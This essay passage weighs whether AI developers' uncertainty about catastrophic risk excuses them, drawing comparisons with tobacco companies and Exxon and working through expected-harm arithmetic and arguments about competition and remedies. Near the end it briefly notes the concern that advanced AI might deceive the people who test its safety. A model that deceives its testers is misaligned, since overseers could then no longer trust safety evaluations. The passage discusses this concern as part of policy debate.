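The opposite position is that uncertainty doesn't distinguish AI developers from tobacco companies and Exxon at all. Those companies were also unsure of much, and recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk. Rapp complains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have never applied the concept of recklessness consistently, so there is no settled probability at which a risk becomes substantial.

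The percentage is often quite low. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and a driver who jumped without asking would be reckless, even if he was 99% sure everyone would survive.

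As Häggström also argues, AI developers can't easily claim they were unaware of the danger, because they have talked about it so often. In May 2023, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a statement, reproduced in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bernstein, in *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, therefore reverses the usual contrast and treats such public warnings as evidence against the leaders of AI. Bernstein argues that social media companies were careless at first and became reckless later, but the leaders of AI were "reckless from the start" because they had known the dangers for years.

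But recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. Amodei's defence is that others would build the technology anyway and that Anthropic makes the outcome safer by taking part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a company stays out of the field. The company has a good reason to join if its example makes competitors more careful and the chance falls to 18%. But if its example makes them hurry and the chance rises to 22%, it has made everyone less safe, whatever its intentions.

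Nobody can measure these numbers, but the industry's history is discouraging. According to Häggström, the founders of OpenAI started it partly because they distrusted DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later started their companies because they distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have sincerely believed it would be the careful one, but together they added three competitors to DeepMind.

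In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport rejects the excuse entirely. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. In his view, a company must stop and try to stop everyone else if it believes its own warnings, and is frightening people for money if it doesn't. He leaves out the possibility that a company reduces the total risk by taking part. But a company that makes this argument ought to show that it is true, since everyone else bears the risk if it is wrong.

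Philip Morris could have made the same excuse in 1963, because its customers would have bought another brand if it had closed. The excuse doesn't work against a law that binds every company, because competitors would have to obey it too and couldn't take over the business. An AI developer that believes its own argument should therefore want such laws, at least if they also bind its foreign rivals.

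### Does it help that AI leaders warn people?

A third position is that the argument about certainty is irrelevant, because the earlier companies did wrong by telling the public less than they believed. If Exxon had been only 60% sure of warming and had said so, it would have behaved better than a company that was 90% sure and called the question open.

AI leaders do well by this standard. Kayser-Bril thinks their warnings are a tactic, but he stresses how unusual such warnings are. Even the nuclear industry, he writes, always played down either the chance of a disaster or its size. Warnings are useful whatever the motive, because voters and governments can act on a danger they have heard about. Smokers who believed the cigarette companies' denials lost a chance to protect themselves.

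But admitting to a risk doesn't give a person the right to impose it. Suppose the landlord with the worn heater tells the tenant that there is a one in ten chance of a gas leak within the year, and the tenant takes the flat anyway because the rent is low. The tenant has at least made a choice. If the gas would also seep into the flat upstairs, though, warning the family who live there doesn't give the landlord the right to risk their lives.

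Smokers are mostly in the tenant's position, although addiction makes their choice less free. In an AI catastrophe, nearly everyone would be in the position of the family upstairs. When the heads of AI companies signed their statement about extinction, The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* compared the warning to being "hectored by a burglar about your house's locks".

Häggström accepts that no large project would ever go ahead if any person it might affect could veto it. He thinks developers instead need democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The developers' warnings are necessary for that consent but don't replace it, because people can't consent to a danger that nobody has told them about.

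The warnings are also incomplete if, as some employees say, the companies are less open about the dangers of their newest unreleased models.

### A likely small harm and an unlikely large one

A company that is less sure of doing harm may still be imposing more risk. Suppose one company is 90% sure that its product will kill 1,000 people, and another thinks there is a 10% chance that its product will kill a million. The numbers are invented. To get the expected number of deaths, multiply the probability by the size of the harm:

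- First company: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 expected deaths.
- Second company: 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths.

Most people would say that the first company "knew" and the second was uncertain, but the second company's expected death toll is over a hundred times higher. Its probability of causing those deaths would have to fall from 10% to 0.09%, or about one in 1,100, for the two expected tolls to be equal.

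A critic can object that these two percentages should be treated differently. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that decision theorists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are known and of "uncertainty" when they are known poorly or not at all. The first company may have taken its 90% from death records, while the second may have guessed. Even good statistics are limited because they describe groups, and the philosopher Burri (2022) argues that the estimates people can usefully consult will probably not fit their particular situation. AI developers have a worse problem, since there are no earlier superintelligent machines from which to calculate a rate.

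So the second company might honestly say that its 10% could be anything from 0.01% to 30%. Its expected deaths would then range from 100 to 300,000, and at the low end it would be doing less harm than the first company.

Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size is least convincing when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but won't say it is enough by itself to forbid the project, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether such multiplication is valid.

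These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 100,000, but they don't show that the second company is imposing as little risk as the first. To show that, the company would need grounds for thinking that the true chance is below about one in 1,100, and a company that calls every estimate meaningless has none. A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25% can't dismiss it as too small for the calculation either. Yann LeCun can reject the calculation more consistently, because he doesn't think that today's methods lead to dangerous machines.

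Even a modest risk becomes serious when it is repeated. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continuing to develop AI, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

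The calculation also leaves out the people a product saves, and this gives AI developers a better defence than their uncertainty does. Cigarettes gave pleasure but didn't cure anyone, while oil did a great deal of good. AI has already helped biologists predict protein structures, and Aaronson accepts his 2% partly because AI might protect humanity from other disasters. If the second company could expect to save 200,000 lives, some people would think its risk worth taking. It would still have to explain why it couldn't get the same benefits from a safer product.

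### Waiting for a remedy

People in all three industries kept working partly because they hoped someone would solve the problem in time. Helmut Wakeham hoped to develop a safer cigarette at Philip Morris, Exxon's planners expected to have time for more research, and Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work.

How far this hope excuses a company depends partly on whether people are harmed before the remedy is ready. Smokers went on dying while Wakeham's chemists worked, so the delay would have killed people even if the chemists had succeeded. Exxon's planners couldn't safely wait for visible damage either, because warming lags behind emissions and new energy sources spread slowly.

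Alexander (2023) explains in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* why AI may be different. Each additional half degree of warming does more harm, whereas AI might do little harm until it reaches a certain level of ability. If developers find a remedy before then, waiting will have done very little harm. In this respect, hoping for a remedy is more reasonable for AI than it was for cigarettes or oil.

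But the developers themselves decide how soon AI reaches that level. Alexander notes that within about a year, forecasters on one website moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. This cut the expected time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. At Philip Morris, by contrast, selling more cigarettes did not give Wakeham less time to design a safer one.

OpenAI answered that researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so building better models also helps them find a remedy sooner. That is plausible, since nobody could have studied how to control language models before they existed. But the researchers Alexander asked said they already had plenty of work to do on existing models and would have preferred more time.

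AI developers may also find it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Wakeham could at least measure how much of a carcinogen was left in the smoke. Häggström argues that safety tests of advanced AI are largely circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish.

### Whom does the old uncertainty excuse?

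The internal documents contain more doubt than the slogans suggest. One could conclude that the tobacco companies and Exxon were less guilty than people think, or that AI developers have less of an excuse, but the same standard has to apply to both. In 1963, Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer thought it likely but not certain that smoking contributed to cancer. If uncertainty is an excuse, it partly excuses that company. If we blame the company anyway, we can't excuse an AI developer just because it is unsure.

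Someone might argue that a cigarette company is guilty if it thinks its product is 70% likely to cause harm, but that an AI developer who puts the likelihood at 20% is not. They would have to explain where the line falls and why. The stronger evidence on smoking might justify treating the two differently, and so might the benefits of AI, but the size of the possible harm from AI is a reason to blame developers even at a lower probability.

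The doubts that existed in 1982 excuse what Exxon wrote in its memos that year, but not what Lee Raymond said in his speeches in the late 1990s. Similarly, an AI developer's honest uncertainty in 2026 would not excuse it for making the same statements in 2030 if the evidence had changed by then.

Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the source of three similar quotations, each saying that the evidence is too weak to justify action. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and one from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. The resemblance doesn't prove that the last group was wrong, because the evidence on AI in 2024 was weaker than the evidence on smoking in 1965. A better argument in the same paper is that governments shouldn't postpone rules on testing and disclosure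 for lack of evidence, since those rules would help to produce it.

People can distinguish honest doubt from a delaying tactic before the outcome is known. According to *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, doubt is useful when those raising it specify how much evidence would be enough, who will do the testing and who will be responsible for a failure. Henry Shaw and P. P. McCall met part of this standard at Exxon in 1980, when they identified the evidence that would end most scientists' doubts.

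AI developers could likewise announce, before they train a model, which test results would make them stop. OpenAI's charter similarly promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Alexander called this a great start but asked who decides when the condition has been met. If OpenAI decides, it can keep saying that the chance is uncertain.
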